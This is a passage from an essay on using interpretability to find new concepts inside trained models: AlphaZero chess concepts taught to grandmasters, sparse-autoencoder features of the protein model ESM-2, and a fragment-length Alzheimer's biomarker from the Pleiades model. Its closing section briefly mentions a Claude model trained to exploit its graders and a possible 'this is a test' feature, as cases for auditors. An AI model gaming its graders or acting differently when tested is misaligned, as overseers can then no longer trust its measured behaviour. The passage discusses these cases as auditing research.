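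Nobody has to name a concept for the search to find it, but the researchers steered the search towards new concepts. They used positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move. They also chose two layers where AlphaZero's games produced more independent directions of activation than grandmasters' games did.

Most of the resulting vectors were of little use, so two filters followed.

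*Teachability.* For each concept, the researchers looked for a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that played chess competently but chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It also did better on random positions, so what it learned was not entirely specific to the concept.

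*Novelty.* The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions found in human games and from k directions found in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions)

The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 original vectors, about 17 would survive both filters. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than the sampled human games do, though some player may still have had the idea.

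### Teaching four grandmasters

The final test involved four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved one set, then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved a new set. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The numbers of correct answers were:

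| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept.

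The larger problem is that the researchers describe no control group. After seeing AlphaZero's answers, a grandmaster might have started looking for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They could have tested it by having another group study unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games, a comparison they had already used for the student networks.

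The test also depended on the model, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero. Since AlphaZero plays better than any person, they probably also became better at playing those positions, but checking their answers with a different chess engine would be a more independent test.

Individual ideas can be checked on a board. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking a pawn move to h6, then retreated it to e3. In the line that followed, White gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was new. The researchers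 concede that it is hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

They published the puzzles but not AlphaZero's code or games, so outsiders can study the ideas but can't repeat the extraction. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) tried a related approach on Leela Chess Zero, an open program of the same kind. The sparse autoencoder had separate features for what two lines of play shared and for how they differed. A probe on these features barely distinguished better lines from worse ones, with F1 scores between 0.54 and 0.58. The published examples, which Poupart picked by hand, showed familiar ideas such as rook threats, and the study included no tests with people. It neither confirms nor refutes the AlphaZero result.

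### Proteins with missing labels

Biology has large databases that experts compiled independently of the model under study. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used one of them, Swiss-Prot, to evaluate SAEs trained on ESM-2, a protein language model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 learns patterns in these chains much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The version studied has six layers of 320 neurons each, and the SAE for each layer learned about 10,000 features.

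The researchers compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs. Recall counted by amino acid would have been misleading, because a feature may mark only two key amino acids in a region hundreds long. One feature marked two positions in every tyrosine recombinase region in the test data and nothing else, so its precision was perfect but its recall was 0.011. The researchers therefore counted recall by region, which raised that feature's recall to 1.

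In the best layer, 2,548 features had an F1 above 0.5 with at least one concept, together covering up to 143 concepts. Single neurons had at most 46 matches, covering 15 concepts. When the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights, hundreds of features still matched individual amino acids, but none matched a biological concept. This control is a stronger test than scoring how plausible the features' descriptions are, because features from random networks can also score well on plausibility.

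Fewer than 20% of the features matched any Swiss-Prot concept, and the rest might include new biology. Some of these turned out to be familiar, such as an unlabelled cluster that responded to glycosyltransferases, a well-known family of enzymes. Simon and Zou relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to interpret others automatically.

Simon and Zou also propose using features to fill gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. Suppose a feature is active on 50 proteins, and Swiss-Prot lists a certain binding site in 48 of them. The feature could be wrong about the other two, or the database could be missing their binding sites. An F1 score would count them as errors either way, so a real discovery would lower the feature's score. A second database or a laboratory experiment could show whether the two proteins have the site, but until then each is only a lead. Simon and Zou released their code and an online browser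 for the features, so other biologists can follow up such leads.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Blood contains short pieces of DNA from dead cells. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* introduced Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model of this DNA built by the company Prima Mente, and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease. The model reads both the DNA sequence and methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described a joint attempt to find out what the disease classifier relied on.

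The training data came from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's. Probes showed that the last layer of Pleiades encoded each fragment's methylation and length. The researchers trained an SAE on that layer and used attribution to estimate which features mattered for the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

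The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but its relevance to Alzheimer's was a surprise. The probes had included length even before anyone looked at the SAE. Goodfire emphasises that the unsupervised work changed fragment length's rank among the hypotheses.

To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates they kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data, and fitted a simple statistical classifier. They built rival classifiers from methylation and from the estimated type of cell the DNA came from. On 25 people from a separate study, the results were:

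| Classifier | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

These figures are very uncertain because the test included so few people. If 12 of the 25 were patients, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08. The intervals also overlap, so the test does not establish that fragment length beats the other two. The final classifier scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, no better than chance, which suggests it was not detecting brain disease in general.

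Fragment length might still reflect how the studies collected their samples. The second group differed from the first in age, diagnostic method and possibly laboratory processing, so a bias specific to the first study would probably not have carried over, but one common to both studies could have. Goodfire acknowledges that it can't distinguish disease biology from such an artefact with this analysis, and says that tests on larger groups are under way. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported the finding but did not independently replicate it. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major discovery in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, but that claim is premature given a test of 25 people.

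The same page describes a newer project that predicts which of 839,000 human genetic variants in ClinVar, a public database, cause disease. Clinical evidence can confirm or refute those predictions, but accurate predictions would not by themselves reveal a new variable.

### Real in the world, used by the model

An outside test avoids some of the problems with decoders and feature descriptions. Even if the nine Pleiades features had been mislabelled, the classifier built from fragment lengths could still be tested on how well it predicted the disease in new people.

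But the test provides little evidence about the network that the idea came from. The 11 measures in the Alzheimer's classifier were chosen using patients' data, and they could predict the disease even if Pleiades did not use them. The evidence that Pleiades uses fragment length comes from attribution, which is only an estimate. A direct test would change the length information in the activations and check whether the diagnosis changed. Simon and Zou did show that changing features in ESM-2 could alter its predictions. An earlier version of the AlphaZero study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested whether amplifying a concept's vector affected play, but only for concepts that people had already labelled. It is therefore less certain that AlphaZero relies on the vectors behind the grandmasters' puzzles than that the puzzles contain good chess.

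A variable can also control a model's behavior even if it does not match the outside world. The Claude model trained to exploit its graders acted on grader preferences that it had learned about from a study that never took place. If a feature for "this is a test" were often active in real conversations, it would detect tests poorly, but it might accurately represent what the model believed. The secret word in the game of Taboo has no counterpart outside the model.

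An auditor who kept only variables that matched the world would therefore discard a model's mistakes, which may be the most important things to find. In the conversation where Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, someone could have asked the user what their first language was. If the user had said English, the idea would have failed the outside test, but the model would still have replied in Russian.
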